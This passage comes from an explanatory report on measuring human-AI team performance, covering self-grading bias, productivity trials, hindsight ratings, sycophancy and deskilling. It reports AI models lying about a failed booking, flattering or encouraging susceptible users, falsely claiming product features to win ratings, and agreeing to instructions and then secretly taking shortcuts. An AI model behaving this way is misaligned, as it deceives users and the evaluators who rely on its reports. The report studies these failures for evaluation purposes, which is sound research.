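A developer who is rewarded for T also has to consider whether a system that admits doubt will lead people to reject right answers. In the example with A = 0.9, suppose that phrases admitting doubt make people reject ten more of every hundred wrong answers. That adds half a point to T. If the phrases also make people reject just 1.4 more of every hundred right answers, that cancels the gain. A hospital that wanted its doctors to catch errors would gladly accept those extra rejections, but a product team that watched only T would probably remove the phrases.

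### Is it rational to accept a better adviser's answers?

People are often right to accept most of an AI's answers. As with the chess teams, people who can't tell when a stronger AI is wrong do best to accept all its answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so they would have scored slightly higher by always agreeing.

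Sometimes even a careful person can't improve on the AI. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines rules that combine two members' answers according to how confident each member is. In their model, once the overlap between the members' errors passes a threshold, no such rule can beat the better member. If two radiologists trained at the same hospital miss the same tumours, comparing their confidence won't find those tumours. The simple formula for the threshold is exact only when both members are close to guessing, so it doesn't show where the threshold lies for a strong AI. The result also doesn't cover conversations that lead to an answer neither member had at first.

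A high acceptance rate isn't evidence of manipulation, and where only good output matters, persuading a stubborn user to accept more answers can help. But the user's reason for accepting still matters. Users who rely on the AI's record know that about one answer in ten is wrong, and can plan for it, for instance by getting a second opinion before an expensive decision. If they accept each answer because it came with a convincing argument, they may believe that nearly all of them are right.

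The difference shows when the AI gets worse. Both teams scored 0.90 when the AI was 90% accurate. Suppose its accuracy drops to 50% on an unfamiliar kind of case, while people keep accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The team with the helpful AI now scores 0.66, because people still reject most of the wrong answers. The team with the persuasive AI scores 0.50, which is below the 0.55 the person would have scored alone.

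## What goes wrong when the human teammate also grades the result?

When the person who worked with the AI also grades the result, they tend to miss the same mistakes they missed while working, so the grade comes out too high. This circular scoring distorts the measurement even if nobody is trying to raise the score. Most of the calculations so far compared the team's answers with correct ones, which are often unavailable outside a test. The easiest substitute is to ask the user how well it went, as Wu and colleagues did by having writers rate the documents they produced with CollabLLM.

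### A perfect grade for imperfect work

Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and its human teammate corrects four of them. Six mistakes remain, so the true accuracy is 0.94. The teammate then grades the 100 finished answers. They have already corrected every mistake they could find, so unless they have learned something since, they mark all 100 as right, which gives a self-graded accuracy of 1.00.

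Now suppose a new version of the AI also makes ten mistakes but writes longer, more tangled answers, and the person catches only one. True accuracy falls to 0.91, while the self-grade stays at 1.00. The self-grade would also be 1.00 if the AI made 30 mistakes and the person caught none.

Comparing a self-graded T with a self-graded H doesn't solve the problem, even though people working alone also overlook their own mistakes. If someone working alone leaves 20 mistakes without noticing any, they also give themselves 1.00. The measured uplift is then zero, although the AI in the first example raised their true accuracy by 14 points. The errors in the two grades cancel out only if people overlook the same number of mistakes with and without the AI.

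Optimisation makes this worse. A developer who made the output harder to check would lose three points if it were graded with an answer key, but none if users graded it themselves. The developer may even gain, because users' ratings also depend on how much trouble they had. In the example, users notice four mistakes per hundred answers in the first version and one in the second. The second version therefore seems more reliable and takes less time to correct, so a developer who relied on user ratings would probably choose it. Training on such ratings rewards hiding a mistake as much as avoiding it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the programs that passed the student programmers' own checks but failed hidden tests contain examples of such mistakes.

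The example assumes that the person learns nothing between finishing the work and grading it. Someone who rereads a report the next morning may well find a mistake they missed, so the real gap between grades and results has to be measured.

### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 16 developers and 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. The developers had worked on the same open-source projects for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI.

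The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers recorded the time for each task themselves, and the 19% figure comes from those records. But they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), yet they got the direction of the AI's effect wrong. Other developers reviewed most of the finished code, and its quality was similar with and without AI. The trial therefore shows that people misjudged how much the AI helped, not that they overlooked mistakes in their work.

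The developers used early-2025 tools and knew their code unusually well, so the slowdown is little evidence about AI coding tools today. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among ten developers from the original trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

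The true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. Many developers who believe that AI makes them faster may now be right, though they may still be wrong about how much.

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, many of whom presumably knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Two extreme cases don't show that the typical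 answer is wrong, but the survey included no check on the other answers.

People can also misjudge AI on much smaller jobs. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but people given the choice used it on 47%. The researchers found no evidence that AI saved time or effort on the simple tasks.

### Ratings that don't match results

Users' opinions of an assistant can also differ from how well they work with it. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve coding tasks either without AI or with one of several models. The programmers could test their code as they worked, but private tests determined whether they had completed a task.

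Two of the models were a smaller and a larger version of CodeLlama. Programmers without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with the larger version took 64 seconds less, and those with the smaller one took 10 seconds more. Yet programmers rated the larger version less helpful, at 3.3 out of 10 versus 4.2 for the smaller one. They also accepted 5% of the larger version's autocomplete suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's.

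Each condition had only about 25 to 40 people, so the difference in acceptance could be due to chance. Ratings weren't always misleading, since GPT-3.5 scored better than both versions of CodeLlama on helpfulness and saved the most time. But users seem to have liked the larger CodeLlama less for reasons that barely affected the results. Its users complained more often about irrelevant suggestions, and its chat replies took about ten seconds instead of five.

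*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduces HALIE, a framework that measures users' opinions separately from performance. The study covered 1,015 sessions with four language models on five tasks. In the crossword task, players rated how helpful and enjoyable the model was, while the researchers measured accuracy against the puzzle's solution. In the summary task, both users and outside graders judged whether a summary was consistent with the original document. The model that did worst on solo benchmarks sometimes matched or beat the others when people worked with it. An evaluator who recorded only satisfaction or only accuracy would have missed part of the result.

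People also overrate the answers they reach with AI. In two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), 246 and 452 participants solved logic problems like those on a law school admission test. In the first study, access to a language model raised scores by about 3 points, but participants overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers normally overrate themselves the most, but this pattern shrank or disappeared when people used AI.

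*SCAN* (2026), drawing partly on Fernandes and colleagues, reports that people who rely more on AI catch fewer of its errors but remain just as confident, and that knowing more about AI doesn't solve this. This closely matches the worked example, where the catch rate fell from 0.4 to 0.1 and the grade stayed the same.

People don't always overrate how well they did, though. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test and, on average, guessed between half a question and one question too low. The error didn't differ significantly between people who had AI help and those who didn't. Predicting a test score is a different task from grading finished joint work, so the results don't directly conflict.

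### Do people overrate work because they helped make it?

People tend to value things more when they have built them themselves, which psychologists call the "IKEA effect." A person who spent an hour on a report with an AI might grade the report too generously for that reason, or might defend one of the AI's suggestions because they had chosen to accept it. Either bias would raise the grade even when the person was able to see the mistakes.

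The METR trial offers little support for this explanation. Experts in economics and machine learning, who did none of the work, predicted that AI would cut the developers' time by 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers predicted 24%, and lowered their estimate to 20% after doing the tasks. If taking part had made people overrate the AI, the outside experts should have been less optimistic than the developers. However, these estimates were about speed, and people may be prouder of a finished product than of how quickly they made it. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM that the work does not fully explain why the developers misjudged the effect (Davison, *Does AI really make coding faster?*).

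It is still unclear whether people are biased toward work they made with an AI. A direct test would have people grade both their own joint work and a stranger's, with the same mistakes in each, but neither the METR trial nor RealHumanEval did this. Having people grade their own joint work would be a problem even without this bias, because they can't deduct points for mistakes they don't notice.

### Giving the grading to someone else

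The obvious remedy is an outside grader who doesn't know which AI the person used, or whether they used one. Let p be the AI's error rate, q the share of its errors that the user catches, and r the share of the remaining errors that the grader notices. The grade is then

G = 1 − p(1 − q)r.

A user who grades their own work and notices nothing new has r = 0, and a complete answer key has r = 1. If an outside grader works independently but is only as good at finding mistakes as the user was, r equals q.

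| | True accuracy | Self-grade | Grader as good as the user | Grader who finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to check (q = 0.4) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.976 | 0.946 |
| Harder to check (q = 0.1) | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.991 | 0.919 |

When the grader is only as good as the user at finding mistakes, making the output harder to check raises the grade by 1.5 points, even though true accuracy falls by three points. Independence isn't enough for an outside grader, who also needs a better way of finding mistakes than the user had, such as more time, more expertise or access to the sources.

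Outsiders may also have less information than the user. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes tests in which AI models were told how to do a job, for example to open each file individually, and often agreed but then took a shortcut. Nine raters who read only the models' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had followed the instructions. The software's log of the models' actions showed what had happened. This was a small test in a single-author preprint, but it is reasonable to conclude that a grader who has to judge how the work was done needs the records as well as the final text.

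The reviewers in METR's 2025 trial were in a better position to judge the code. They usually worked on the same project and applied its standards. The developer then made the changes they asked for, and the trial included that time in its result, so code that looked finished but needed repairs didn't count as fast work.

### Using tasks with a measurable result

Evaluators can avoid relying on anyone's opinion by choosing tasks whose results they can measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

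The participants' opinions of their work don't affect the script's running time. But the pilot compares two AIs on a single task, so it doesn't show how much either one improves on a person working alone. A script could also run faster because someone had removed a necessary step, so an evaluator would have to check that it still trained the model properly.

Measuring the amount of work instead of its result can be as misleading as asking the user. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, although the tasks took longer. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar gap in a newer study, in which developers with AI wrote much more code but didn't release correspondingly more new software.

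Many jobs, including most strategy papers and difficult letters, have no measurable result. A team score that covered only measurable jobs would leave out the work where a user is least likely to notice that something is wrong.

### Grading after the consequences are known

When there is no answer key, an evaluator can wait until the user knows more, and even a minute may help. In RealHumanEval, programmers accepted fewer suggestions from the larger CodeLlama than from the smaller one, but the suggestions they accepted from it were more likely to still be in their code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Unlike the acceptance rate, this measure was consistent with the time saved.

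Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS*, a paper on training AI systems, that a rating given straight after a conversation is partly a prediction of how things will turn out, and that the AI can influence that prediction. A shopping assistant can earn a high rating by falsely saying that a television has the feature the customer needs. If the customer gives the rating after the television arrives, the false claim no longer helps.

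Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so the researchers had a language model simulate the outcome and then collected the rating. The simulation may be inaccurate, but it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so exaggerating can't improve the simulated outcome. During training, a language model also played the customer and gave the ratings.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a certain screen resolution, and had to ask the assistant about products whose features they couldn't see. They decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The utility score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by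 the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, although one assistant left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The same people gave the immediate and later ratings, so new information can make a user a much better grader.

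The experiment's conditions favored hindsight ratings more than real life does. Customers who bought a product learned right away whether it was suitable, and the researchers could calculate utility because they had set the requirement themselves. But customers who bought nothing learned nothing more, so an assistant that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase would not lose points in the second rating. In real life, a bad clause in a contract might not matter until a dispute five years later, long after the developer had replaced the model. Some mistakes never have a visible consequence, and training on hindsight ratings does not teach an AI to avoid them.

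### When only the user knows what was wanted

Sometimes only the human teammate is qualified to grade the result. If a woman uses an AI to write a eulogy for her father, an outsider can check the dates and the grammar, but only she can judge whether it says what she wanted to say about him.

The evaluator can still split the job by having outsiders check the facts while she judges the rest. She could also write down what the eulogy has to include before she sees any AI text. This list would serve the same purpose as the shopping requirement in the RLHS experiment. Without the list, a fluent draft might make her forget a story she had meant to tell, and she would give full marks to a eulogy that left it out.

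A list made in advance can be wrong too, because people often work out what they want while writing. If the AI suggests a better story, a strict comparison with the list would count the improvement as a failure. She could also grade the eulogy again a month after the funeral, or choose between two drafts without knowing which the AI had influenced more. Her later opinion may also be wrong, because the AI's version may have changed how she remembers her father. If the list and the later grade disagree, the evaluator can report both, but has no independent way to decide which reflects what she wanted.

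## What happens when a system is tuned for user satisfaction?

A system tuned for user satisfaction can learn to agree with people, praise their work and hand over finished answers when a question or correction would help more. Researchers call this sycophancy. It matters for team scores because a developer with no answer key may use satisfaction as a stand-in for T. Good evidence shows that people often give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, but the effect is uneven, and people sometimes prefer a partner that leaves them something to do.

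### From a rating to a habit

Suppose a user shows an assistant their plan for a café, in which the rent is far below the market rate. The assistant could praise the plan and add a polished section on marketing, or it could ask where the rent figure came from. Only the user can answer that question, and answering it might keep them from opening a café they can't afford. But the question gives them more work and no finished page, so if they rate the reply immediately, they will probably prefer the praise.

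A company can collect such reactions as thumbs-up ratings, as choices between two replies, or as retention, meaning whether people come back. It then trains a reward model to predict them. For choices between two replies, the usual formula is

P(first reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two replies. Training makes high-reward replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Under the standard penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of giving the first reply instead of the second by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

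Training can therefore turn a weak preference in the data into a strong tendency in the model. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people chose the more agreeable of two replies in three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply, the preferred reply was more agreeable 35.5% of the time, less agreeable 24.9% of the time, and tied the rest of the time. If a reward model attributed this difference to agreement alone, the reward gap would be ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. With β at 0.1, training would then raise the odds of the more agreeable reply from even to about 35 to 1.

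That illustrative calculation probably exaggerates, because the agreeable reply may have won for being clearer or more complete. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tried to separate such causes in an earlier analysis of the same dataset. It described each pair of replies by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. With the other features held equal, people somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs, but also favoured truthful ones.

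Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, also had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid. Much of the preference for agreement involved valid claims. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, results differed between the datasets. Arena voters chose the more agreeable reply more often, by 23.4 percentage points. In the Community Alignment dataset, raters from five countries chose the less agreeable reply slightly more often, by 2.3 points.

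Training can shift a model's behavior in either direction, so raters who prefer corrections can produce a model that corrects people. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a similar result by Shapira and Benade, in which the direction of the shift depends on the bias in the comparisons.

### What happened when developers trained on thumbs

The best-known failure in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts,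 fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users. The user trials relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so they judged the update by much the same signal that had helped to distort it. But OpenAI changed several things at once and gives no figures, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the thumbs ratings.

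In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to users played by language models. They then trained it toward replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down, and repeated both steps several times.

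In one task, the model's booking tool failed when it tried to book a ticket. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when they heard about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

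A team score averaged over many people could easily miss this. If 100 people take a test and the assistant ruins the work of two, the average falls by at most two points out of 100, and a small improvement for the other 98 would cancel the loss.

The researchers deliberately wrote feedback rules that a model could exploit, and no real users took part. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find susceptible users if they exist, but not how many there are or whether the much larger models of 2026 would behave the same way.

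### What pleased users may lose

Experiments with real people suggest that a model's agreement can change what they do next. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model instructed to treat that person's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

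People who used the agreeing model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The agreeing model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain these differences. Yet people rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. A company that switched from thumbs-up ratings to retention would therefore have favoured the same model.

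The experiment compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral adviser, so some of the difference may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves too much. The researchers had also chosen ambiguous kinds of conflict, so some participants were probably in the right. But a companion experiment with 804 people used written scenarios in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. The agreeing reply raised people's sense of being right by about two points and lowered their willingness to make amends by about one and a half. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants in all.

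Ratings from real conversations follow a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, and for ones in which people handed the AI their moral judgments or personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development.

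The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe cases had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall.

When the transcript showed that the harm had probably occurred, ratings varied with the type of harm. People who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't really theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI wrote, and later said things like "it wasn't me". However, the classifier recognised these cases partly by such expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

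People who leave ratings aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. Still, if users had noticed and disliked handing over their judgment, the risky conversations should have received below-average ratings.

### When people prefer to have a part

Users aren't always most satisfied with a system that does everything itself. In the target-catching game, people preferred partners that left them more targets to catch. Writers were more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the model it came from, which asked fewer questions.

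Adding flattery does not always raise satisfaction either. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version still ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default version and 9% for the strongly agreeable one.

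The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one of the versions. Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the default. The two agreeable versions scored no better than the default. A developer who tuned this model for satisfaction would therefore have a reason to avoid the accuracy-first style, but no reason to make the default more sycophantic.

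The instructions changed both the model's tone and how often it disagreed, so the experiment can't separate their effects on satisfaction. If people disliked the model's bluntness rather than its corrections, a developer could make the corrections friendlier and keep both accuracy and satisfaction.

In a second experiment, 198 other people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. The accuracy-first version, which was the least satisfying in the first experiment, seems to have led people to put in more effort. They added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups, although only the difference from the mildly agreeable version was statistically clear. A language model graded the final emails, and the grades did not clearly differ between groups.

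Choosing replies with a reward model built from people's preferences can also have little effect, in either direction, on how often an AI takes over someone's judgment. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited the AI to do this, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best. Picking from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply took over the person's judgment.

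### Choices that change nothing

If people like contributing to the work, a developer can please them by letting them contribute or by just making them feel that they do. Suppose an assistant that writes wedding speeches asks whether the speech should be warm or witty and which of three stories to open with. It then writes almost the same speech whatever the user picks. The user sees only one speech, so they can't tell that their choices made little difference.

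Suppose users rate the speech 4.0 out of 5 when the assistant asks them nothing, and asking raises the rating by 0.3. If the assistant follows their choices, a few turn out badly and the average drops by 0.1. The assistant then gets 4.2 for asking and following the answers but 4.3 for asking and ignoring them, so training on ratings favours asking and ignoring the answers. The numbers are invented, but the result requires only that people enjoy being asked, can't see what their answers changed, and sometimes choose worse than the AI would.

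To test whether the user's answers affected the speech, an evaluator could change the answers, run the assistant again and compare the two speeches. The speeches would have to differ more than two written from the same answers, since language models vary from run to run. The difference also has to matter, because otherwise an assistant could pass by changing one adjective. The evaluator could show the user both speeches without labels and ask which one fits what they had chosen. If users get this right only half the time, their choices had no noticeable effect.

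People can also underestimate their own contribution. A user who mentions in one sentence that the groom's father died last month may change the whole wedding speech, yet feel that they did nothing because the AI wrote every word.

People's sense of having contributed can also change later. The people who regretted sending messages written by Claude had made the final decision themselves, and some had probably felt in charge when they pressed send. Those who did would have reported on a questionnaire then a contribution that they later disowned. None of the experiments above measured both felt and actual contribution, so it is unclear how often the two differ.

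### Do the remedies work?

In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let bad behaviour block a release even when users' ratings look good. The last promise addresses the mistake most directly, since OpenAI had seen the warning and overruled it. But OpenAI made these promises days after the failure, so they don't show whether the changes worked.

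Sycophancy tests can miss exploitative behavior that results from training on ratings. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to exploit users often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than they had before the training, and the one that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Older tests may also have become too easy. In a small trial, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used an older set of questions and found almost no sycophancy in recent models, but a test based on social and moral dilemmas still detected some.

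*FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved support. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. Telling the models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then failed more often to support users who deserved it, and about half of these new failures were severe. A developer who tests only for sycophancy could therefore end up with a needlessly cold model.

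Changing the training data has had mixed results. Williams and colleagues replaced up to three quarters of their training data with standard safety examples. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, the assistant trained on the filtered data stopped lying about the failed booking but learned to talk users out of travelling.

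Replacing users' ratings with an AI judge's doesn't necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen values could increase or decrease inappropriate agreement, so the wording of the judge's instructions matters. They recommend recruiting more representative raters and checking that the data doesn't reward agreement with invalid claims, which fits the contrast between Arena and Community Alignment.

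Some of the pressure toward sycophancy arises after training, so changing the reward may not remove it. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before their question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. An assistant that stores information about its users might therefore become more sycophantic even if its developer never trained it on thumbs-up ratings.

Longer-term measures look more promising if they record how things turned out. Ratings given once the outcome was known exposed the misleading shopping assistant. Retention is also a longer-term measure, but people in the conflict experiment said they were more likely to return to the model that had made them less willing to apologise. For the café owner, a useful measure would be whether the rent in the plan matched the rent in the lease they were later offered, not whether they came back to the assistant for help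 with the menu.

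## What do single-session scores miss about people's own skill?

A single session shows how well a person works with an AI that day, but not whether they are getting better or worse at the work themselves. If they lose skill, the team score, T, may stay the same while uplift, the gain they seem to get from the AI, goes up. In some randomised trials, people who practised with an AI did worse without it than people who never had one. In others, they did better, and the result seems to depend largely on whether the AI does the person's thinking for them.

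### When a loss looks like a benefit

Suppose an insurance assessor approves every suggestion from an AI that is right on 90 of every 100 claims. Every three months, the insurer has the assessor judge 100 new claims without the AI.

| Month | T | H (without AI) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 90 | 57 | 33 |
| 6 | 90 | 55 | 35 |
| 9 | 90 | 52 | 38 |
| 12 | 90 | 50 | 40 |

T stays at 90 all year, and synergy stays at zero because the AI alone also scores 90. Uplift rises by a third, because it is T minus H, and a ten-point fall in the person's skill raises it as much as a ten-point improvement in the team's work. The AI's vendor could truthfully claim that the product is worth ten points more to the assessor than it was a year ago.

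An evaluator who measured H only at the start would report an uplift of 30 all year, which would also hide the loss.

If the assessor did check the AI's answers, lost skill would lower T, but not by much, because it matters only on the ten claims that the AI gets wrong. T would fall from 93 to 92 if the assessor corrected three of these at the start of the year and two at the end. A small update to the AI could easily hide that drop.

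### Practice and delegation

A simple model produces the numbers in the table. Let S be the person's unaided skill, in points out of 100, and let d be the share of the work that they delegate to the AI. Each month, skill changes according to

S(next month) = 0.985·S + 0.9·(1 − d).

The person forgets 1.5% of their skill each month and gains up to 0.9 points through practice. These figures are invented, chosen so that someone who starts at 60 and does all their own work stays there. After twelve months, someone who delegates everything drops to 50, and someone who delegates half drops to 55.

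Suppose a developer is choosing between two assistants. The first gives the person finished answers, so d is 1 and T is 90. The second makes the person attempt half the cases first, so d is 0.5, and because this takes time, T is only 88. A developer who scores each session separately will choose the first. The person's skill is fixed when a session starts, and any effect the assistant has on next month's skill appears only after scoring ends. CollabLLM and UserRL have the same limit, since neither scored anything that happened after the conversation ended.

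If a buyer thinks a point of unaided skill at the end of the year is worth w points of T, the second assistant is better when 5w > 2, or w > 0.4. Scoring by the session amounts to setting w to zero. Ranking the assistants by uplift is even worse. At the end of the year, the first assistant has an uplift of 40 and the second has 33, so the one that did more damage to the person's skill wins by seven points instead of two.

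Adding up T over the year wouldn't solve the problem. A person who approves everything scores 90 however little they know, so losing skill never lowers the team's score in later sessions. The developer would have to include H in the score or add sessions without the AI.

### A falling baseline in Polish clinics

Something close to this may have happened to doctors in Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four clinics that introduced an AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. A trial at the clinics switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did some procedures without it. The researchers compared unaided procedures from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

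The doctors' adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one precancerous growth or cancer, fell from 28.4% before they had any AI to 22.4% in later procedures without it (a drop of 6.0 points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5). In that later period, their rate with the AI was 25.3%. A hospital that looked only at the later period would credit the AI with an uplift of 2.9 points. But 25.3% is 3.1 points below the same doctors' rate before they had any AI, although that difference could be due to chance after adjusting for the patients' characteristics.

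Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials of these systems may have overstated the benefit by comparing AI with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this claim is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

The study's before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding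 that AI alone caused the decline.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

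| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically clear change was the inexperienced doctors' gain while using the AI. Among the experienced doctors, three did worse after using the AI than before, and three did better.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, since they tested doctors after the AI had gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If so, the Polish doctors had probably got used to looking less hard rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like, and their attention might have recovered within months. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on their AI, because it gave them no measurable help. The confidence interval for that group also runs from roughly a five-point fall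 to a two-point rise, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

Learning with the AI from the start may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures in later procedures, but they reviewed past records of only six people.

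### Skill that never forms

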